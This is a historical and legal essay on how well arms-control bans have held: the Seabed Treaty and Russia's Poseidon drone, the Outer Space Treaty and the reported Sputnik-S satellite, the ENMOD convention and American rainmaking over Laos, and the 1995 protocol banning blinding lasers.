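Russia is developing Poseidon, a weapon that may test the wording of the Seabed Treaty. It is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone, about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, that a submarine carries to sea. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. *DE* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, quotes Putin as saying in July 2026 that the weapon was in its final stage of preparation and would soon go on combat duty. The Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry it, was on sea trials in the White Sea by August, according to Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets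 sail for the first time* (2026). Specialists cited in Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026) expect the first Poseidons to be on duty by the end of the decade.

Article I forbids the parties to "emplant or emplace on the seabed" any nuclear weapon beyond the coastal zone, according to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*. The treaty does not apply to Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo while it is aboard a submarine or on its way to a target, because it is not on the seabed. But the Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov says that a Poseidon could also wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The treaty would still not apply if the torpedo waited in open water, but if it waited on the bottom, whether the treaty applied would depend on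 what "emplace" means.

The ban arguably applies to a Poseidon left on the seabed, because the article covers weapons as well as structures and makes no exception for a weapon with its own engine. A Poseidon left there for months would be much like a nuclear mine. Russia could reply that to emplace something is to install it, and that a vehicle able to leave at any moment is more like a submarine resting on the bottom. The negotiating history gives this reply some support, because the Americans described large fixed structures when they explained what the treaty would prevent. The text does not settle the question, but Russia may never need an answer, because the treaty does not restrict submarine patrols. The specialists in the Chinese report expect Russia to build more submarines of the Khabarovsk's type so that at least one is always on patrol.

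Compliance would be hard to check on either reading. The American case for relying on observation depended on violations being big, slow to build and numerous. Boltenkov says a waiting Poseidon would be hard to detect, and claims that the weapon could destroy everything along an enemy's coast. If even part of that claim is true, a country might find it worthwhile to hide only one or two.

The Seabed Treaty also leaves Russia free to put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own shore. A nuclear-powered drone could travel from there to a distant coast.

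## Is the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit holding?

The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit falls between the Antarctic and seabed treaties, and Western intelligence services reportedly think that Russia is preparing to break it. Both superpowers had found out beforehand what such a weapon can do in space. In July 1962 the United States fired a missile from Johnston Island in the Pacific and detonated its 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres up, in a classified test called Starfish Prime. People in Hawaii saw the sky glow and turn red. The explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites that were then circling the Earth or went up over the next few weeks, according to Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*

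At that height there is almost no air to carry a blast wave, and most of the lasting harm came from electrons. The bomb's radioactive debris released huge numbers of them, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped them in a belt around the planet. Satellites received more radiation each time they crossed the belt, which wore out their solar cells and electronics. The explosion could therefore damage even satellites launched after it. Telstar, an American communications satellite, was launched the next day and failed within months. The radiation also damaged Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite. A nuclear explosion in orbit cannot be limited to an enemy's satellites, and this one harmed those of the United States, which set it off, and its closest ally.

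The Soviet Union exploded its own bombs high above Kazakhstan that autumn. About 15,800 working satellites are now in orbit, according to a European Space Agency estimate that Cotterell quotes. Navigation, banking and telecommunications depend on them. Some detect missile launches, and a government that suddenly lost these satellites might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

### From a resolution to a treaty

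President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that states apply the approach of the new Antarctic Treaty to outer space. Nothing came of it for three years. Western governments put a ban on orbiting weapons into larger disarmament plans that the Soviet Union would not accept, and Moscow refused to deal with space unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. In August 1961 Khrushchev boasted that the rockets that had carried the cosmonauts Gagarin and Titov could carry other loads and bring them down anywhere on Earth.

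Raymond Garthoff, a State Department specialist in Soviet military affairs, helped to work out a different approach, which was to pursue the ban on orbiting weapons separately from the disarmament plans and without insisting on inspection. He later described it in *Banning the Bomb in Outer Space* (winter 1980–81). In September 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He added that nothing would do more to encourage a Soviet programme than an American one. The American military chiefs had doubts about a ban without inspection.

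The Soviet position changed after the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready for an agreement on orbiting weapons. President Kennedy welcomed the idea in his speech the next day. On 17 October the Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation. It called on all states to refrain from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in outer space.

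The resolution was not legally binding, but it needed no Senate vote and no text on verification. This suited Kennedy, whose test ban had just been through a long Senate debate. The United States thought its own tracking systems were good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit, although tracking a satellite does not reveal what it carries.

In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect on 10 October. Article IV turns the wording of the 1963 resolution into a binding promise not to "place in orbit" any object carrying weapons of mass destruction. It demilitarises the Moon in terms close to those of the Antarctic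 Treaty, but in orbit it bans only weapons of mass destruction. States may still build and store a nuclear weapon designed for orbit, so long as they keep it on the ground.

### A poor way to bomb a city

By 1963 both superpowers could have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. American officials had studied the idea and thought it much worse than the intercontinental missiles they were already installing, for reasons of cost, accuracy, command and safety.

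A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, but the planet turns underneath it, so it passes near any given city only a few times a day. A country that wanted to be able to strike at any moment would need a large fleet of armed satellites. Each bomb would need its own big rocket to reach orbit, and the country would have to replace it when it wore out because nobody could service it there. A missile in a silo is always within range of its target, and a technician can repair it.

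Accuracy was also worse. To hit a target on the ground, an orbiting bomb has to fire a braking rocket at exactly the right moment. It travels at almost eight kilometres a second, so a burn that starts one second late moves the point of impact by nearly eight kilometres. The order to attack would have to reach the satellite by radio, perhaps while it was on the far side of the world, and an enemy might jam or imitate the signal. Satellites can also fail and fall to Earth, as the Soviet naval satellite Kosmos 954 did in 1978, scattering pieces of its nuclear reactor over northern Canada. Each bomb in an ageing fleet would have carried the same risk.

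Gilpatric said publicly that bombs in orbit made no military sense for either side. On this account, the two governments renounced a weapon neither needed, much as they soon would on the seabed. But governments can still want a weapon of little military use, and the Soviet Union was then developing one nearly as poor as bombs in orbit.

### The fractional orbital bombardment system

In 1962, before either the resolution or the treaty, Soviet engineers began work on a missile that Americans called the fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. An ordinary intercontinental missile rises more than 1,000 kilometres and comes down over the Arctic, in view of the early-warning radars that the United States had built to face north. FOBS instead put its warhead into an orbit less than 200 kilometres up, then used a braking rocket to bring it down before it had gone once round the Earth.

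The warhead flew so low that it stayed below a radar's horizon until late in its flight. It could also fly the long way around the Earth and arrive from the south, where the United States had hardly any radars. The likely purpose was to destroy bombers and command posts before they could react. In exchange, the Soviet Union accepted a smaller warhead than the same rocket could have carried as an ordinary missile, and worse accuracy.

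On 3 November 1967, 24 days after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters about the Soviet tests and said they did not breach the treaty, because the weapon would not complete a full orbit and there was no sign that the test vehicles had carried nuclear warheads. His point about warheads is hard to dispute, but his argument about the full orbit is much weaker, since the warhead does reach orbit and would keep circling if its braking rocket did not fire.

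McNamara had reasons to be lenient. The United States had considered a similar weapon and dropped it, and he expected new over-the-horizon radars to give warning of an attack. Accusing Moscow of a breach would have endangered a treaty less than a month old over a weapon that did not greatly worry him. It would also have been legally awkward, because even on a strict reading, a missile in its silo is not in orbit, and the Soviet Union would have broken the treaty only by firing it, at the start of a nuclear war.

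The Soviet Union installed the missiles in 18 silos at the Baikonur launch site from 1969. The missiles lost much of their value in the early 1970s, once American satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch anywhere. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned fractional orbital missiles by name. The United States never ratified it, but the Soviet Union had taken the missiles out of service by early 1983.

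The 1991 START treaty repeated the ban and expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, omitted the ban and expired in February 2026, so no treaty now in force clearly prohibits a fractional orbital weapon. According to American officials, China flew a vehicle most of the way round the world in 2021 and released a hypersonic glider from it. China said the flight was a test of a reusable spacecraft.

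The Soviet weapon's designers chose a partial orbit before the ban existed, because a surprise attack needs only one pass, so Article IV did not keep the weapon out of permanent orbit. But the episode weakens the argument that nobody put bombs in orbit simply because they made poor weapons. The Soviet Union paid for 18 inferior missiles to gain a few minutes of surprise. Without the understanding of 1963, either government might have paid for orbiting bombs out of fear that the other was doing so, which is the danger Gilpatric had described.

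### The 2024 allegation and the Russian veto

In February 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a satellite-borne nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. The White House said Russia had not deployed it. President Putin replied that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space. American attention turned to Kosmos-2553, a satellite Russia had launched in February 2022 into an unusually high-radiation orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Russia said the satellite was there to test electronics. American officials doubted this, though nobody claimed it carried a bomb.

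On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to adopt a resolution that reaffirmed Article IV. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The Russian ambassador argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space, and that the American text was meant to make Russia look bad. Russia and China had proposed an amendment along these lines, but it did not get enough votes.

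The Russian complaint has some substance. Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, and Russia had been asking for a wider treaty long before 2024. But that gap does not justify voting against the existing ban. The draft also went beyond Article IV by asking states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. A government with such a programme would have had good reason to object to that clause.

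The gap over other weapons is no longer only theoretical. The Russian think tank PIR Center wrote in *CHAPTER 5. OUTER SPACE* that as of 2025 no country had put a purpose-built strike weapon in space. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that the Pentagon operates weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). These are not nuclear weapons, so they do not breach Article IV, but they make it easier for Russia to say that the United States militarised space first. Some experts now want governments to update the treaty, according to PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026).

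### Sputnik-S

A new report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency found that Russia was still working on a nuclear space weapon, Space.com reported on 20 November 2026. The agency thinks the weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites belonging to many countries and companies (David 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

Three days later, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a satellite armed with a nuclear explosive, named Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026) gives the most careful account of their findings. The warnings date from early November, and some NATO states have since shared them with one another. Russia has reportedly kept the finished satellite near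 Moscow for several years. It could launch within 60 days, and the weapon would be ready for use soon after reaching orbit. The German armed forces' Space Command thinks the launch could come before the end of December.

The American columnist David Ignatius had already used the name Sputnik-S in December 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as an operational version of Kosmos-2553. If that is right, Russia tested the satellite first and kept the bomb on the ground, and so far it has not violated the Outer Space Treaty. Article IV of the treaty allows a finished weapon to be stored outside Moscow, just as it allowed the Soviet silos at Baikonur.

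How likely a launch is remains unclear. Lewis points out that the German stories variously write that Russia "could" launch, that the services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. These are different judgements, and the reports do not preserve the wording or the level of confidence in the original warnings. Much of the coverage abroad was firmer than this. Geo News' *Russia ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, told readers that the services had concluded that Russia plans a launch this year. In June the head of Germany's Space Command had spoken only of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology, according to Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*

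The Russian embassy in Berlin called the story groundless and part of a propaganda campaign, and said Russia strictly observes the Outer Space Treaty. The Russian state news site Vesti more fairly pointed out that the story rests on intelligence assessments, not confirmed launch preparations. Western governments have published no evidence that would let outsiders judge the story.

There was no public report of a Sputnik-S launch by 5 December 2026. Xinhua's *Russia launches Soyuz-2.1b rocket carrying spacecraft* (2026) reports that Russia launched a military-run rocket from Plesetsk, in the country's north, on 3 December, and that the Defence Ministry did not specify the purpose of its cargo. The cargo seems to have been harmless. Sputnik's *Russia's Bureau 1440 Launches 3rd Batch of Low-Earth-Orbit Broadband Satellites* (2026) reports the company's announcement that a third group of its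 satellites reached orbit that day, and the launch tracker EveryLaunch's *Soyuz 2.1b · 16 x Rassvet-3* lists sixteen of them on the rocket. The lack of a Sputnik-S launch so far is only mildly reassuring, because 60 days from early November runs into January.

### Russia stops reporting its military satellites

A separate dispute came to light the following week, when the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who catalogues everything launched into space, noticed on 1 December that Russia had stopped declaring military satellites to the United Nations (Lausson, 2026, *La Russie cesse de déclarer ses satellites militaires à l’ONU*). *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026), published by Space.com on 3 December, describes this as a violation of a fifty-year-old agreement.

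That agreement is the Registration Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974 and the Soviet Union ratified in 1978. Each party must send the UN Secretary-General basic facts about the objects it launches, including a designation, the date and place of launch, the main features of the orbit and their general function. Moscow had already been reporting voluntarily under a 1961 General Assembly resolution. Russia was still filing launch data in March 2025, as the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) shows.

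The change began with a Russian law of July 2025, in force since 1 January 2026. Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) explains that the law stops information about Defence Ministry satellites from reaching the civilian body that oversees space activities. Russia then applied the same rule to its reports to the UN. Its filing for February 2026 lists a weather satellite launched on the 12th but omits Kosmos-2600, a military satellite launched on the 5th. McDowell believes Kosmos-2600 was the first satellite omitted under the new policy.

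Russia can hardly defend this in law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to carry out a treaty. The practical loss is smaller than the headlines suggest. McDowell told reporters that radar and telescopes can still follow the satellites, although outsiders will no longer learn their official names or purposes, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. Nobody expected Russia to register a nuclear weapon, and the official purposes were never very informative. For decades Russia described many of its satellites as serving the needs of the Defence Ministry.

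The new policy could still help to hide a breach of Article IV. Until 2026, a Russian military satellite missing from the register would have attracted attention, but now they are all missing, so Sputnik-S would not stand out. There is no public evidence that Russia changed its law to hide a breach, and a country at war has other motives for saying less about its military satellites.

### What has changed for Russia

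No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, as Cotterell observes. For most of the past six decades, though, the only use anyone had in mind for such a weapon was bombing the ground, and missiles did that better. The record shows that the ban was enough to keep two wary rivals from deploying a weapon they did not much want, but it offers very little evidence about whether the ban would restrain a state that does want one.

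Russia may now be such a state, because a bomb meant to destroy satellites avoids most of the old objections. It never has to come down, so it does not need a braking rocket or good aim. One or two would be enough, so Russia would not have to pay for a fleet. Command and safety are still problems, but they are easier to manage with one satellite than with hundreds.

The number of likely targets has also grown, and most of them belong to countries other than Russia. Prime Minister Mishustin said in November that Russia had almost 400 spacecraft in orbit, according to Vesti. That is about one in forty of the world's working satellites. Ukraine's forces have relied heavily on Starlink, an American broadband network of thousands of small satellites, and in 2022 a Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets. Starlink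 has too many satellites to shoot down one at a time, but a nuclear explosion could disable much of the network, along with almost everything else at similar altitudes.

But Russia does not need to break the ban to do this. Starfish Prime went up on a missile, and a Russian missile could carry a warhead to the same height today without Russia placing a weapon in orbit. The explosion would violate the Partial Test Ban Treaty either way. Keeping the bomb in orbit would mainly give other countries less warning and let Russia make a standing threat, since everyone would know it was overhead. These advantages matter, but much less than the ability to destroy satellites, which Russia already has.

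Russia would also be threatening its own satellites and those of China, whose support it needs and which abstained in 2024 instead of joining the veto. Russia's stake in orbit is growing, since the satellites launched on 3 December belong to a network it is building to rival Starlink. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could ruin that network too. Russia might therefore prefer that others believe it can launch Sputnik-S, without ever launching it.

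Russia could leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice but has not said that it will. Its embassy denied the German reports and invoked the treaty, which suggests that Russia still sees some disadvantage in being known to break it. In November it also agreed to hold talks with the United States and China on nuclear risks. But no treaty sets out a procedure for checking what a satellite carries, so if Russia launched Sputnik-S and called it something else, other governments would have to decide for themselves whether to believe it.

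## What did the treaty against environmental warfare achieve?

States banned bombs in orbit before anyone had put one there, but the 1977 convention against hostile use of environmental modification techniques (ENMOD) was only partly preemptive. It covers man-made earthquakes and tidal waves, which no army could produce. It also covers changes to the weather, and the United States had spent more than five years trying to use rain as a weapon before anyone drafted the treaty.

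### Rainmaking over the Ho Chi Minh trail

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along dirt roads through Laos that Americans called the Ho Chi Minh trail. Every summer the monsoon turned these roads to mud. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed seeding clouds to keep them muddy for longer. Aircrews carried out 56 trial seedings over Laos that October, and the American commander in the Pacific concluded that rainmaking could be a valuable tactical weapon. The operation, code-named Popeye, ran in each rainy season from 20 March 1967 to 5 July 1972.

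Crews looked for rising air inside promising clouds and dropped cartridges of silver and lead iodide into it. The iodide makes very cold water droplets freeze, which releases heat. The warmed air rises faster and draws in more moist air from below, so the cloud grows until it collapses into a shower. The effect normally lasted about half an hour. Planners hoped the extra rain would soften road surfaces, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

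The U.S. Senate's *Weather Modification* (1974), a record of two hearings, includes a top-secret briefing on the results of the cloud seeding. Crews flew 2,602 sorties and used 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. The agency calculated this from the number of cartridges and the state of the air, because there were too few ground stations to measure the difference. The briefing officer, Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable".

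The figures he gave for 1971 do not show much either. Sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 enemy supply movements a week in early April and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon alone would have cut traffic sharply. One of the two steepest weekly falls in June came when seeding was heaviest, and the other during a typhoon. Crews judged more than nine-tenths of that month's cartridges successful. Yet reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage on only 46 of the 329 stretches of road that the Pentagon counted as influenced by seeding.

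### How the programme became public

The Pentagon kept Popeye more secret than the bombing of the same roads. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson revealed it in March 1971, and Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, later told senators that he had first heard of it from Anderson's column. Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, asked the Pentagon for the facts. After three months its research director replied that they were classified, so Pell published the correspondence, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. In 1972 he and 13 other senators proposed an international ban.

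Seymour Hersh described the rainmaking in the New York Times on 3 July 1972, two days before the last mission. The timing suggests that publicity helped to end the programme, though American troops were leaving Vietnam anyway. That month the government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it became feasible, as FAS records, but the promise did not mention rain.

Congress had trouble getting accurate answers even then. In April 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird testified that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. In January 1974 he wrote to correct this, saying he had only just learned of operations there in 1967 and 1968. Crews had released 1,115 cartridges over North Vietnam.

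After the secret briefing, Pell remarked that a great effort had produced very little. He worried less about rainmaking than about what might follow it, and asked whether someone might one day create and steer a hurricane, or set off an earthquake with an underground charge. His case for a treaty was therefore mostly preemptive, although a weapon already in use had prompted it.

### From Pell's resolution to the treaty

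On 11 July 1973 the Senate adopted Pell's resolution by a large majority. Its draft treaty would have banned all weather modification as a weapon of war, including making rain or fog, and any research aimed at such weapons.

Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who favoured some kind of treaty, told Pell's subcommittee that this went too far. It might forbid an air force to clear fog from a battlefield, and he thought dropping rain on civilians was more humane than dropping bombs on them. Military research on clouds was also hard to separate from civilian research. But he also worried that a narrow treaty might lull people into believing that governments had dealt with the danger, even though peaceful attempts to take a neighbour's rain could also start wars.

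The White House ordered a Pentagon study on 25 January 1974, the day of that hearing. *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense* found no militarily useful way to modify the oceans, the ground or the upper atmosphere. Even for fog and rain, it described the state of the art as "minimal". It still called continued research essential, in case another country made a breakthrough.

At their Moscow summit in July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss the "most effective measures possible" against the dangers of environmental warfare. *Environmental War*, a 1975 Carnegie Council article, called this language ambiguous. In August the Soviet Union raised the subject at the United Nations, which surprised American officials, who had wanted to keep it in private talks.

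Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, met officials on 28 August to choose among three options: no limits, a ban on techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, and a ban on all hostile use. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* show that they thought little was at stake. Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department pointed out that the United States could not do most of what the middle option would prohibit. When someone claimed that the country could cause earthquakes, an arms control official replied that this would work only if the enemy moved onto the fault first. Kissinger noted that research could continue under either ban, and that both sides would probably reconsider in a major war.

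According to *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, the military chiefs were the only ones in the government who still preferred no restraints.

The Soviet draft of 1974 was much broader than anything the Americans were considering. It would have banned states from developing environmental warfare techniques as well as using them, and its examples included burning vegetation and flooding land. *A Sleeping Giant*, Jarose's 2024 study of the negotiating record, describes how the United States set out to replace it. On 21 August 1975 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Jarose thinks the text was mainly American, partly because its main test repeats a phrase from a 1974 Pentagon position. The records do not make clear why Moscow accepted it.

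Other delegations were harder to persuade. The examples in the drafts included earthquakes, tidal waves and changes in ocean currents, and a West German delegate warned against sounding like science fiction. Several governments wanted examples that countries without advanced technology might recognise. The superpowers moved the list from the treaty to a set of accompanying understandings. The American delegate confirmed that large-scale use of herbicides could count as a violation.

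The General Assembly approved the convention on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, and 34 countries signed it on 18 May 1977. It took effect on 5 October 1978, when Laos became the twentieth state to ratify, according to Science for Peace's *ENMOD = Convention Prohibiting Military Use Of Environmental Modification Techniques* (1982). The US had intended most of Operation Popeye's rain to fall on Laos. FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention* records that the US Senate gave its consent in November 1979 by 98 votes to 0.

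### What the superpowers kept

ENMOD forbids only hostile uses with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects that harm another party. It does not restrict peaceful uses or research, including military research. Pell's draft and the first Soviet draft would both have stopped governments from developing environmental weapons, but the final treaty allows them to do so.

The threshold also protected the one kind of environmental warfare that armies could attempt. Jarose reports that the Pentagon insisted on it, apparently to keep the option of making fog or rain for tactical purposes. The superpowers clearly gave up man-made disasters, which they could not produce, but it is debatable whether the treaty would permit another Operation Popeye.

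### The record since 1978

The convention has 78 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom. Another 16 states signed but never ratified, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). There is no public record of any party making a formal complaint.

The first review conference, in 1984, achieved very little. Jarose reports that 34 parties attended, while UNODA reports 35. They disagreed about whether the treaty covered only future techniques or existing ones too, and the conference ended by reaffirming its support for the disputed article.

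The second review conference, in 1992, had a real case to discuss. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had set fire to Kuwaiti oil wells and polluted the sea with oil. Argentina called this a clear-cut example of what ENMOD prohibits, and at least three other governments took a similar view. But Iraq was not a party to the treaty, so the treaty did not bind it.

Some lawyers doubted that the fires would have violated ENMOD even if Iraq had joined. Laura Edgerton argued that the fires did not meet the treaty's definition, which requires manipulating natural processes, because Iraq was not trying to change the climate. Adam Roberts thought that ENMOD applied only when an attacker used natural forces to do the damage, not when an attack simply harmed nature.

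The 1992 conference made that distinction harder to defend. Its members agreed that military use of herbicides violates ENMOD if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes harm above the threshold. Spraying a forest kills the trees without turning any force of nature against the enemy, so Jarose concludes that ENMOD must also cover other simple methods, such as deliberate burning. Her logic is good, but the parties did not accept it in 1992. Some still treated ENMOD as a treaty about exotic future weapons with a single exception for herbicides, a position that the Canadian delegate found inconsistent.

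No third conference has been held. If ten years pass without a conference, the UN Secretary-General must ask the parties whether they want one, and ten favourable answers are enough to convene one. When the Secretary-General asked, fewer than ten parties said yes.

Parties have had occasions to use the treaty since then. Jarose argues that if Russia deliberately destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023, it probably broke ENMOD, to which both countries belong. Any complaint would go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In UN talks on space, Brazil has suggested that ENMOD could apply to deliberately destroying satellites. Jarose and Brazil are both trying to apply a treaty that many legal scholars had dismissed as a "toothless tiger".

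### A norm that held, or a ban on the impossible?

No government knows how to cause an earthquake or a hurricane, so the absence of such attacks is not evidence that ENMOD worked. Rainmaking is a better test, because the United States had used it as a weapon for five years and the programme was cheap. No party to the treaty is publicly confirmed to have done the same since 1978, perhaps because the treaty made rainmaking disreputable.

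Soyster's briefing suggests a simpler explanation. Seeding works only where heavy rain is already likely, and the extra rain matters only where the enemy depends on primitive roads. He called this combination almost unique to Southeast Asia. Even there, the Pentagon could not show that seeding worked. The United States had also stopped seeding six years before the treaty took effect, so the press and the Senate deserve more credit for ending it than ENMOD does.

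The treaty achieved slightly more on herbicides, which did work. Several countries' military manuals now describe their widespread use as a violation of ENMOD. But President Ford had already renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear ground around American bases, in April 1975, before the superpowers submitted their drafts of the treaty.

The more convincing reading is therefore that ENMOD banned something impossible, although governments did not regard the whole field as worthless. According to the Pentagon study, disturbing the upper atmosphere might one day disrupt enemy radio and missile detection. The military chiefs opposed every restraint, which they would not have done if they had seen nothing to lose. ENMOD did close off some future options, at least on paper, but it has never had to restrain a party that clearly had such a weapon and wanted to use it.

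### ENMOD and geoengineering

That could change as interest in altering the climate grows. Lazard (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Planetary Power*, finds that governments and companies working on geoengineering increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, writes that the United States and China are beginning to treat atmospheric modification as a national security matter. Razdan (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *Why the atmosphere could become the next geopolitical battleground*, reports unease in several countries about weather manipulation in cross-border rivalries.

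The treaty can add little to this debate because it does not restrict peaceful climate intervention. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports research finding that international law weighs against solar geoengineering, but ENMOD by itself would not stop a government that wanted to cool the planet. The treaty would matter if a government changed the weather to hurt a neighbour, but the neighbour would have to show that the harm was the purpose of the scheme and not a side effect. That would be difficult if the same aerosols were also lowering temperatures elsewhere. Ten parties could call a conference to discuss how the treaty applies to such a case.

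## How were blinding lasers banned before they were used?

In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted Protocol IV to the CCW, which forbids them to use lasers designed to blind people permanently or to transfer them to anyone. Companies in China and the United States were ready to sell such weapons, whereas ENMOD had mostly prohibited things that no army could do.

Armies had used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. Those lasers can blind people by accident. Much of the negotiation was about how to ban lasers designed to blind people without restricting the others.

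### What a laser does to an eye

A laser's narrow beam keeps its energy concentrated over long distances. If the light is visible or near-infrared (about 400 to 1,400 nanometres), the eye focuses it onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), this focusing makes the light about 100,000 times more intense. A beam that would do little to the skin can therefore destroy part of the retina.

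The laser's heat kills the tissue it strikes. A very short pulse also causes a shock wave that bursts blood vessels, and the blood can spread and block vision even when the burn is off to one side. Watts quotes a researcher who, in an accident with a laboratory laser, heard a pop at the back of the eyeball and then saw streams of blood. Doctors had no treatment that could reverse the damage.

A blinding laser damages the eye in less time than a blink. Goggles protect only against the wavelengths their makers expected, and engineers can build a laser that fires several wavelengths at once. Binoculars and gun sights increase the danger because they direct more light into the eye.

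Ordinary military lasers carry the same risk. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, points out that the rangefinder on the American M1 Abrams tank works at 1,064 nanometres, well inside the dangerous range. Human Rights Watch describes a 19-year-old German who was watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away when he saw a red flash and lost some sight in both eyes.

### What was ready by 1995

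American companies began developing laser weapons in the mid-1970s. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on them, by some estimates, and had prototypes of at least five. It sent two of these, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991, but troops did not use them. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers mounted on an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy optics, but acknowledged that it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The Army planned to buy about 2,500, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

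The Chinese arms company Norinco was more open about its weapon's purpose. In the spring of 1995 it exhibited the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use. Norinco claimed the ZM-87 could injure eyes at two to three kilometres and blind people temporarily at ten.

The claim that states banned these weapons before anyone used them needs some qualification. In her history *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the only blinding laser anyone had deployed was the "Laser Dazzle Sight", which Britain put on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew. Peters reports four incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft in late 1989, one of which damaged a crew member's sight. A few months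 earlier, the two governments had signed an agreement to prevent such incidents.

Lasers probably caused casualties in war too, though no army is known to have fought with one built mainly to blind. American military medical analysts thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War. In 1991 an American soldier in the Gulf lost the sight in one eye after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC described the soldier as one of the first known victims of a blinding weapon, but the flash could equally have come from a rangefinder.

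### Twenty years of proposals

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). It raised the subject again at ICRC meetings in Lucerne and Lugano in the mid-1970s, where lasers were discussed under headings such as "Future Weapons" (Stop Killer Robots, 2014). Some experts there thought such weapons were unlikely in the near future. The states negotiating the CCW then rejected Sweden's proposed ban. Watts explains that they disagreed about whether blinding caused unnecessary suffering and feared that a ban would affect their other lasers.

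In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states interested in the weapons objected. Most others knew nothing about them and, by Doswald-Beck's account, thought they were science fiction. Sweden met the same indifference at the UN General Assembly that year and the next.

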